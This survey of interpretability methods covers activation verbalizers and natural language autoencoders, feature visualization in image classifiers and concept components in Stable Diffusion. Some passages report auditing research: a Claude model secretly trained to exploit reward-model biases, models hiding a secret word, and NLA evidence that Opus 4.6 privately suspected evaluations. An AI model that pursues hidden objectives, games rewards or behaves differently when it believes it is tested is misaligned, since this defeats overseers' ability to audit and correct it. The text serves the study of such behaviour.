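A description can be useful even if most of its claims are false. For example, one text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of the singer Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description correctly indicates that the text is about someone's real name, but gives that name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then "Scott Gellell". A reader could use the description to pick the right continuation and still be misled about the details.

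When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, confabulation and bad writing increased with the FVE, and a combined index of the two correlated with it at 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims on Claude, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count claims. All these checks compare descriptions with the input text, so they can't show whether a sentence about the model's own beliefs or plans is true. Auditors most want to rely on those sentences.

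### Proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. For example, an activation might point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The correct description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbalizer earns nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the noise makes left hard to tell from up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to identify the direction as left, and the verbalizer earns a reward.

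The new reward reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% on Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% on Gemma-3-12B, and from 81.3% to 72.8% on Apertus, a third open model. The descriptions were about as useful as before, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) directly rewarded true claims during the last 50 of 550 training steps. A judge model gave the verbalizer credit for claims the judge could verify and penalised false ones. It neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them. The added reward substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text, but the NLA became somewhat worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied a similar reward throughout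 training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one described a text about a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement" and its location as a "likely university setting".

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make descriptions less informative about how the model solved maths problems and about when the author of a text lived, even as the reconstructions keep improving. Training for the highest FVE may therefore produce a worse tool.

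Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During training, small linear classifiers read chosen facts from the target's activations, and the target gets an extra reward when the classifiers succeed. In the toy setting, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly only 44–46% of the time with RECAP and almost never without it.

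A separately trained probe could also distinguish the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. (AUC is the probability that a true claim gets a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is chance.) Researchers can therefore check a description without trusting the verbalizer. But this works only for facts that someone chose in advance, and only for a model that its developers are willing to train further.

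### Whose knowledge the descriptions contain

A description can be true without revealing anything about the target model, because the verbalizer might recover the prompt from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this for Patchscopes and LatentQA in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They first gave the verbalizer the original text instead of activations, using a standard set of factual questions, such as what a country's currency is or which sport an athlete plays.

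| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Answering from the prompt text alone did as well as either method or better, so a high score on these questions is no evidence that a verbalizer decodes knowledge from the target model. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text matched LatentQA on most of the six question types, which confirms that the activations contain enough of the prompt for a verbalizer to answer this way.

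A fair test needs facts that the target knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. They trained target models on biographies and interviews of these people, then asked verbalizers without that training about the targets' activations. There were three versions:

- In the original version, the attributes fit common associations with the person's name, so a verbalizer can do well by guessing.
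- In the shuffled version, the same attributes are reassigned at random, so guesses from the name usually fail.
- In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are made up.

LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and never in the fantasy version. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the verbalizers produced answers that matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones. The answers were apparently guesses based on the names.

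In a follow-up, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the fantasy facts too. Its average score over the six attributes was then 0.24 when the target had also been trained on the facts and 0.27 when the target had not, so training the target on them made no visible difference to the answers.

However, the follow-up has at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing alone would produce scores well above zero. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, which suggests that the facts may have been barely readable there. If so, the verbalizer's low scores show that it answers even when it has little information, not that it overlooks information it has. That is still a problem for someone who sees only the answer.

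### Recovering facts that are missing from the prompt

Activation oracles have passed a test that rules out copying from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. Since the word isn't in the prompt and the oracle's training included no activations from these models, its correct answers must come largely from the activations. On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

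Other tests of oracles were less encouraging. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested an oracle on politically sensitive topics that Chinese models lie about. The oracle answered more readily when it received no activations. It had the same censored knowledge as the model under study, so a correct answer may have come from the oracle itself. The post also found that an oracle could barely tell which of two answers a model was about to give (AUC 0.55).

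Similar evidence exists for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents an NLA and a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). Agents with the NLA could find this motive without access to the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it inherited that model's knowledge of the biases. This is useful for an audit, but a description could still come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, a possibility Li and colleagues raise.

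In Bazzani and Mossing's test, Qwen3-8B guessed an author's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the author's text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The descriptions therefore contain information that the model doesn't report when simply asked. But the verbalizer may have inferred some of that information itself, and the test doesn't show whether the target model uses it.

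The best evidence for NLAs may be a case where their descriptions led to a discovery that researchers could confirm independently of the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, often before any plausible cue in the prompt. This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

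### Editing a description to change the output

An edited description can also serve as an intervention. For the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

Δ = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

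When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the successful lines were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" on the older Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

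Because the edited text contains "mouse", the vector might simply make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt in which even numbers earn a reward, followed by a user request for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. With this vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number.

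Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with that content. The experiment would then show that the reconstructor can write instructions into an activation, but not that the original sentence described the activation accurately. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

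A test on maths problems shows why such edits need a control. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma-3-27B answered 561 instead of 6. The description of its activations mentioned pseudoprimes, and 561 is a well-known one. Editing the description to mention powers of two corrected the answer. But over 65 such problems, a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers and the edit for a random other problem corrected 10. The content of the edit seems to have mattered very little, so the correction is not strong evidence that the description had identified the mistake.

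Anthropic uses NLAs in safety audits to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts had at least one description that mentioned a test, compared with 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model's own text never mentioned a test. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model. Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The descriptions therefore track some difference between tests and normal use, but that difference may not be the model's belief that it is being tested.

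### Four readings of one multiplication

An independent researcher used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, which reads layer 20, to study how the model multiplies. For 7 × 24 = 168, the descriptions contained other multiplications whose results had the digit the model was about to write, in the same position: 9 × 12 = 108 for "1", 2 × 8 = 16 for "6", and 12 × 14 = 168 for "8". Across many problems, the digit in the description matched the model's answer 90.5% of the time, compared with 15% for shuffled pairs.

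Either Qwen had worked out the digit by layer 20, or the verbalizer, a copy of Qwen, had finished the calculation. On 137 digits that Qwen got wrong, the description contained the same wrong digit 88 times and the correct one only once. The verbalizer was therefore not doing correct arithmetic, but as a copy of Qwen it could have done the calculation and made the same mistakes. When the researcher changed a digit in the description and put the reconstructed activation into Qwen, Qwen output the new digit only about 5% of the time.

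A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied with a patching experiment. It took average activations from problems whose answers had a particular digit in a particular place and inserted them into other problems. This had very little effect at layer 20. Between layers 22 and 24, the patched-in answer became steadily more likely, and the effect was complete by layer 24. The logit lens had barely begun to show the answer at that layer.

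The original poster then trained a linear probe at each layer. At layer 20, the probe identified the digit 50.8% of the time and ranked it in the top three about 90% of the time. But the Anthropic researcher pointed out that the probe was about as confident at layer 5, where the model had almost certainly not done the multiplication yet. Attention had probably already moved information about the two factors to that position, and the probe could infer something about the answer from it.

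The probe thus detects the answer too early, and the logit lens detects it too late. Patching can mislead in other ways, but its advantage here is that it uses the rest of the model as the decoder, so it detects the answer only once later layers can use it. By that standard, the answer is not quite available at layer 20. The NLA was probably decoding the information needed to compute the answer and doing part of the remaining computation itself, which would also explain why editing its descriptions so rarely changed the digit.

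## Feature visualization, or images optimised to excite a unit

The decoders described so far start from a component or activation and produce words. Feature visualization instead searches for an input that makes a component as active as possible. In a network that classifies photographs, that input is an image. The method needs no second model to interpret the component, because the network itself computes the component's activation.

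Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, and a "unit" can be either a channel or a single neuron. Researchers usually study Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an older classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Climbing the gradient

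The idea goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. In the notation of a later survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, simplified here, the goal is to find the image

x* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x. For a channel, a(x) is usually the average over all positions. The search works as follows:

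1. Start from an image x of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives the change in activation for a small change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Repeat this, typically a few hundred times.

The finished picture shows only the reading side of the unit, meaning what it responds to and not what it writes.

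### What the regularisers add to the picture

Steps 1 to 4 alone don't give a recognisable picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that the result is an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a classifier. To get something a person can read, researchers add a regulariser R, which penalises unnatural images:

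x* = arg max [a(x) − λ · R(x)]

An image's score is its activation minus λ times its penalty, so λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 8, and a picture of a curve has an activation of 7 and a penalty of 1. With λ = 1 the scores are 2 and 6, so the curve scores higher, although it excites the unit less. With λ = 0.2 the scores are 8.4 and 6.8, so the noise scores higher. The researcher's choice of λ therefore determines which picture appears for the same unit.

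In practice, researchers combine several methods, some of which change the search itself instead of adding a penalty. Olah and colleagues describe these effects:

| Method | What it does during the search | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Smooth areas, with real edges suppressed along with the noise |
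| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step | Less high-frequency noise |
| Learned prior | Keeps the search close to images that a separate model of natural images considers likely | Photorealistic objects, which may come from the separate model |
| Diversity term | Optimises several images at once and rewards differences between them | More of the things that excite the unit, and sometimes unrelated details such as eyes |

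A picture's realism is poor evidence of what the unit responds to. If the unit responds to fur, a learned prior might produce a picture of a complete dog, because fur in natural photographs usually belongs to an animal. With weaker regularisation, the picture contains fewer such additions but looks less like anything the network normally processes.

Even regularised images push units far beyond their normal activations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that these images almost always excite units about ten times as strongly as the most exciting photographs do. When the researchers stopped the search at the activation level of those photographs, the images had low contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features, so this method produced recognisable images only at activations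 that photographs don't reach.

A single picture can also lead people to misname a unit. In one example from Olah and colleagues, the picture has eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Adding a diversity term to the optimisation produces some pictures without eyes and one with upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mainly to fur texture. Photographs that excite the unit broadly confirm this, and include a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another unit responds to cats, foxes and cars, and no single name covers all three.

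Olah and colleagues found that images optimised for random directions, meaning random combinations of units, often look interpretable too, though less often than images for single units. A clear picture is therefore only weak evidence that a direction is especially important to the network.

### Whether people can predict a unit from its picture

If a picture explains a unit, people who see the picture should be able to predict what will excite the unit. Borowski and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1. In each trial of their main experiment, participants saw nine reference images that excited a channel strongly and nine that excited it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that excited the channel more. The reference images were either optimised images or ImageNet photographs, and a control condition had none.

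Ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% without references. The optimised images clearly contain information about the channels, but photographs were more useful to people. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise. Experts did no better than the others. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs.

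One objection is that the comparison favours photographs, because the images to be judged are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain what units do on natural inputs. The reply is good for practical purposes, but people can pick the right photograph without knowing what excites the channel. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs that excite it most show whole dogs, so a participant who believes it responds to dogs will pick the right photograph almost every time.

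### Predicting the effect of a change

To tell whether a unit responds to eyes or to dogs, one has to change an image. If the unit responds to eyes, covering a dog's eyes should lower the activation much more than covering its tail. Predicting this requires knowing what causes the activation, not just what usually accompanies it, so such predictions are a causal test of understanding.

Optimised images should also do best on this test. Olah and colleagues recommend optimisation because it separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely occur alongside them. In a photograph, a dog's eyes appear with the rest of the dog, but optimisation doesn't favour adding the rest unless it also excites the unit.

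In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly excite a unit and made two copies of each. They put a square patch on both copies, placed where it lowered the unit's activation most in one and least in the other. Online, 323 participants saw nine reference images and tried to pick the copy that excited the unit more. Two of the researchers did the same trials for an expert comparison.

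The table compares these results with the earlier ones:

| Experiment | Optimised images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues: pick the more exciting photograph | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues: pick the less harmful patch | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The optimised images helped slightly, but no more than photographs did. Without any reference images, people were right 60% of the time, probably because some patches cover obviously unimportant areas such as sky. Always picking the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time.

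The task may have been too hard to reveal a small advantage for optimised images. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, and even the two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects on the unit. Still, the experiment does not support the claim that optimised images show causes better than photographs do.

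### Larger models and harder comparisons

Inception-V1 is small and old, so its units might be unusually hard to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of picking which photograph excites a unit more, using 767 units from nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks.

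People answered correctly about 80% of the time on every model when they had photographs as references. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs on every model tested with both. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Optimised images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but still less helpful than photographs.

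All these trials used the photographs that excite a unit most and least. For two models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were optimised images. The pictures apparently help people recognise inputs at the far end of a unit's range, but help little with inputs even slightly below it.

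### Whether a visualization takes the same route as a photograph

People may do badly with optimised images because the network processes them differently from natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations change completely while its accuracy on ImageNet barely changes (from 69.146% to 68.744% in one case). They then tested whether an unaltered Inception-V1 also processes the two kinds of image differently.

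They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". If the optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. At each layer, the researchers measured the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images:

- s_same compares photographs of the same class, for example two cats. This is the most that one could expect from a good visualization.
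- s_diff compares photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. This is the similarity of unrelated images.
- s_vis compares the optimised image for a class with photographs of that class.

They then put the last number on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

For instance, if s_same were 0.50, s_diff 0.30 and s_vis 0.34, the result would be 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. The optimised image would be much closer to an unrelated photograph than to one of the right class.

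The researchers ran this check on ten randomly chosen classes, with ten optimised images for each:

| Part of Inception-V1 | Similarity of optimised images to photographs of the same class |
|---|---|
| First two thirds of the layers | Roughly as low as between photographs of different classes |
| Last third | Rises towards the output |

In most of the network's layers, a picture optimised for "cat" is about as unlike photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes are. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The mismatch extends beyond low-level details, where it would be harmless, to middle layers that earlier work describes as responding to object parts.

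The unfamiliarity of the optimised images is not enough to explain this result. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one with new examples of the ImageNet classes and one with classes that are not in ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets were still much more similar to each other than the optimised images were to ImageNet photographs.

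This is good evidence that optimised images for output classes don't show how the network gets from a photograph to a class. The implications for hidden units, which researchers more often want to explain, are less clear because the check covered only last-layer units in one network. The correlation also counts every unit in a layer, including those that respond to backgrounds, so a picture that isolated exactly the relevant features might score lower than a full photograph.

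Passing the check would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass, but it would not show that the unit responds only to the grass.

### What the theorem rules out

A better search might avoid the problems found so far, so Geirhos and colleagues ask how much one could learn from a perfect visualization. They treat a unit as a function f that gives each image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search finds an image with the highest activation and one with the lowest, and reports both activations, f_max and f_min. They then ask how well someone with this information could predict f on another image.

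One can always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that no other way of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit f and any prediction method, there is another function f′ with the same visualization for which, on some image,

|f′(x) − prediction| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

This is still true if we know that the function is a neural network, that it never decreases as its inputs increase, or that it is made of straight pieces.

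A case with a single input x between 0 and 1 shows why. Take these two functions:

- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1.
- f₂ rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there.

The functions f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the same visualization fits both. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The example also proves a second theorem, that the visualization can't guarantee a correct answer even about whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

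Some very simple functions are exceptions. If f is constant, or a straight line with a single input, the two extremes determine it completely. Knowing a strict enough limit on how fast f can change may also help.

This is compatible with the 82% accuracy in the human experiments, because the theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and the functions that ordinary training produces may be much more predictable than that. Participants also had an easier task than the one the theorem covers, since they compared two photographs from opposite extremes. The theorem shows that a picture can't by itself prove how a unit behaves on other images, however good the optimiser is, but it doesn't show that visualizations are usually misleading. Geirhos and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to a handful of the photographs that excite a unit most.

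They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to be more accurate when the angle between the first steps of the search was smaller (rank correlation −0.36). The straightness of the whole path had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02), so the evidence is preliminary.

### Optimised images and signal vectors

A linear unit is about the simplest kind there is, but even its optimised input can differ from the concept that it detects. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the filter that detects a concept from the signal vector, an estimate of the direction in which the concept changes the activations. They build on a model in which an activation h is a sum of two parts:

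h = αs + βd

Here s is the direction of the concept and α is the concept's strength. The distractor d stands for unrelated variation, and β is its strength. A filter w that measures α correctly must have w·s = 1, and w·d = 0 so that the distractor doesn't affect the measurement.

If s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), the filter is w = (1, −1), because w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. The unit-length vector that excites this filter most is about (0.71, −0.71). The concept never changes the second number, which is negative here only because the filter uses it to cancel the distractor.

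The signal vector comes from data instead. If z = w·h is the filter's output, the estimate is

ŝ = cov(h, z) / var(z)

This measures how the activations vary along with the filter's output. If α and β are independent, the formula gives ŝ = (1, 0), which is the concept's own direction.

A real visualization optimises pixels, so the earlier layers limit which activations it can reach, and the regularisers limit them further. But the example shows how an image could excite a unit more than any photograph does and still contain things that are not part of the concept. These things come from the filter itself, so better regularisers would not necessarily remove them.

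The distinction between the filter and the signal vector also matters for interventions. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the filter to find where in an image a concept is present, and the signal vector to test how the network's predictions change when the concept becomes stronger or weaker. A picture optimised for the filter doesn't directly show either of these, and is an especially poor guide to the effect of adding the signal vector.

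### One line of evidence among several

Supporters of feature visualization don't claim that the pictures are sufficient. Olah and colleagues write that on its own it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and that researchers should combine it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend always combining it with other methods, and using it to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis.

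The choice of methods to combine with feature visualization matters. In the patch experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants who saw five photographs together with four optimised images did no better than those who saw only one kind. Both kinds of image show what activates a unit most strongly, so adding one to the other may do little to rule out rival explanations.

The best-known example of supporting optimised images with other evidence is the work on curve detectors, units in Inception-V1 that respond to curved edges at particular orientations. Their optimised images show curves, which suggested the name. In studies published in 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues tested this interpretation in other ways. They examined photographs that activate the units to different degrees, and drew artificial curves to measure how the units respond as orientation and curvature change.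 They also traced how the weights build curve detectors from simpler units, and wrote a set of weights by hand that reproduces the behaviour.

These tests could have failed even if the pictures were clear. For instance, a unit that responded to the fur in a curved animal's outline would not have responded to a plain drawn curve. Writing the weights by hand also tests whether the researchers understand how the network computes the feature, which a picture that excites the unit cannot show. The optimised images were a useful starting point, but most of the support for the name comes from the other evidence. Gathering that evidence took far more work than making a picture, so it is hard to repeat for thousands of units.

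### Visualization inside an image generator

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extend the method to an image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This model turns noise into an image over many time steps, working on a compressed version of the image called a latent. A feature can play different roles at different time steps, so they choose up to three steps at which it is often among the most active features. They then optimise the latent to excite the feature at each of those steps, and convert the result into a picture.

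One study compared optimised images for the raw channels of one layer with those for SAE features from the same layer. Most of the images for raw channels had no clear meaning. The image for one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws and fur, and the training images that excited that channel showed various animals. Many SAE features gave clearer images, such as roses, cables and human figures, which also matched the training images that excited those features.

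One feature's optimised images show strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training images that excite it have no object or texture in common, but their compositions follow the same diagonal. Someone looking only at the training images could easily miss this. The optimised images suggest that the feature responds to the diagonal, which is simple to test, for example by mirroring the training images and measuring whether the activation drops.

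The comparison between raw channels and SAE features is not fully controlled. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings by eye, using 30 channels and 30 SAE features, and used different regularisers for the two groups. They also ran each case with and without added noise and reported the better result. Some of the clarity may therefore come from the settings.

They attribute the poor pictures for raw channels partly to unnatural activations. One channel reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use. But the diagonal feature, whose pictures they count as a success, reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4. So an activation far above the normal range doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes.

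Beginning from noise didn't work, so the researchers started each search from an image generated while steering with the same feature. The optimised picture could therefore reflect what the feature produces rather than what excites it. For the human-figure feature, the starting image probably didn't create the result, since steering mostly gave plain grey-blue images while the optimised pictures showed people at two of three time steps. At the third, they were plain and resembled the starting image.

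## Images generated from isolated attention subspaces in Stable Diffusion

An image generator can serve as its own decoder. A researcher switches off most of the pathway from the prompt to the image, leaves one component in place, and examines the image the model generates. Bae and colleagues used this method to make the pictures that support their claim about Van Gogh's style. Because the later layers still run, the method avoids the main fault of the logit lens and would decode both components of the toy model correctly.

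### From the prompt to the picture

In Stable Diffusion, a CLIP text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and cross-attention layers feed these vectors into the picture at each step of turning noise into an image. Cross-attention works like attention in a language model, except that positions in the picture attend to tokens in the prompt. One head adds

Δz = A · c · W_OV

to the image features, where c stands for the token vectors. The matrix A gives the weight of each token at each position in the picture, and W_OV converts the tokens' content into visual features. For "a red car under a tree", A determines where "red" has an effect and W_OV determines what it adds there. A changes from step to step as the picture takes shape. W_OV stays fixed after training, so researchers can analyse it without generating any images.

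Bae and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split each head's W_OV into components. Each component has a strength σ, a reading direction u in the space of text vectors, and a writing direction v in the space of image features. On their project page, they count 195 heads and 12,480 components in Stable Diffusion 2.1, or 64 per head.

### Choosing the components for a concept

To find the components for Van Gogh's style, the researchers compare a base prompt such as "a mountain" with "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They average each prompt's token vectors into a single vector and score each component i by

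d_i = σ_i · (concept vector · u_i − base vector · u_i)

They then rank the components of all heads by the absolute size of d_i and keep the top few per cent. An invented head with four components shows how this works. The first two columns of numbers give σ_i times the prompt's strength along u_i:

| Component | "a mountain" | "a mountain in Van Gogh style" | d_i | In the top half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
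| 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | No |

The ranking selects component 3, as one would hope. But it also selects component 1, which is more active without the style than with it, because only the size of the difference counts. The score also ignores the attention weights, so a component can score high because of a token that hardly any part of the picture attends to.

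The selection also includes many components. The top 10% of components in Stable Diffusion 2.1 is 1,248 directions, and the top 20% is 2,496 (about 13 per head). Removing a concept from the larger SDXL model takes 20–30% of 83,200 components, according to the project page.

In an earlier step, the researchers scaled whole heads, turning the 20 highest-scoring ones up or down. This changed the strength of the style, but sample images suggest that it changed other things too. Scaling the selected components instead left more of the picture unchanged, so the researchers prefer them.

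### Only these components, or all but these

Bae and colleagues generated two kinds of image for each concept. For the first, they set every component except the selected ones to zero, to test whether the selected components are sufficient to produce the concept. For the second, they set only the selected components to zero, to test whether those components are necessary to produce it.

Images generated from only the selected components showed artistic styles as patterns of texture and colour without a scene. For the neon concept, they showed glowing outlines roughly where neon light would be in a city street, and for nudity, they showed whole human figures with some context. Removing the selected components made the concepts disappear. For nudity, this required removing the top 15–20% of components, after which the model drew clothed figures or empty scenes.

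The researchers conclude that the model encodes styles as separable patterns but needs a more holistic encoding for content. The pictures have simpler explanations. Both prompts in the Van Gogh pair mention a mountain, so the subtraction largely cancels the mountain before any components are selected. One would expect components chosen this way to produce a style without a scene, however the model encodes styles.

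The whole figures may come from the generator's other layers, which have learned what pictures usually look like. If the selected components carried only "bare skin", those layers might still draw a person around it, much as learned priors turn a response to fur into a picture of a dog.

Image generators commonly use a technique called guidance. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, used a guidance scale of 7.5 in their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the images from isolated subspaces were also generated with guidance, even a faint trace of a concept could dominate them.

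### How much the selection guarantees

The pictures are not an independent test of the selection. In these versions of Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects the picture only through cross-attention. If the model can produce a Van Gogh-style picture from a prompt, whatever distinguishes the two prompts has to pass through these heads. Because the researchers keep the components in which the prompts differ most, it is unsurprising that the resulting picture resembles that difference.

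*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for scientists, calls this kind of reasoning circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to study and to draw conclusions about it. Here, the researchers use the concept contrast to choose the components and then test whether those components reproduce the contrast.

Random directions would also concentrate a difference in a few components. If a head's 64 directions were random, the largest tenth of a vector's coefficients would hold on average about 44% of its squared length, and the largest fifth about 65%. Multiplying the coefficients by unequal σ values would concentrate the squared length further. So the finding that a concept occupies a small part of the components means little without a comparison to these figures.

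The paper's plot of head outputs has the same problem. Outputs for the base prompts and the concept prompts form separate clusters at first, and the clusters overlap after the top 10% of components are removed. The project page calls this causal evidence. Removing the components that differ most between two prompts would bring the prompts closer together for any concept and any set of directions at right angles to each other. In the four-component example, removing components 1 and 3, which differed most, reduces the distance between the two prompts from 3.6 to 0.5.

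Bae and colleagues also found that Van Gogh and Monet share more components than less related concepts do. This is reasonable, but the overlap may come from the text encoder. If the encoder gives "in Van Gogh style" and "in Monet style" similar vectors, their largest coefficients will tend to fall on the same components in any basis.

The pictures provide some information about the writing directions, which play no part in the selection. If the later layers ignored what the selected components wrote, the isolated pictures would not have looked different for Van Gogh, Picasso and neon. These differences support the claim that information about each concept reaches the picture through its components, but they don't show that it does so mainly through those components or that the components are specific to the concept.

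### Matching the components to words

Bae and colleagues also decoded the components into words. They did this for one concept, nudity, using the top 10% of components in the two heads that responded to it most. The procedure was:

1. Subtract the base prompt's average text vector from the concept prompt's, which gives a difference vector Δc.
2. Rebuild Δc from one head's selected reading directions alone: Δĉ = Σ (Δc · u_i) u_i.
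3. Compare Δĉ with the vectors of all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, and list the 16 with the highest cosine similarity.

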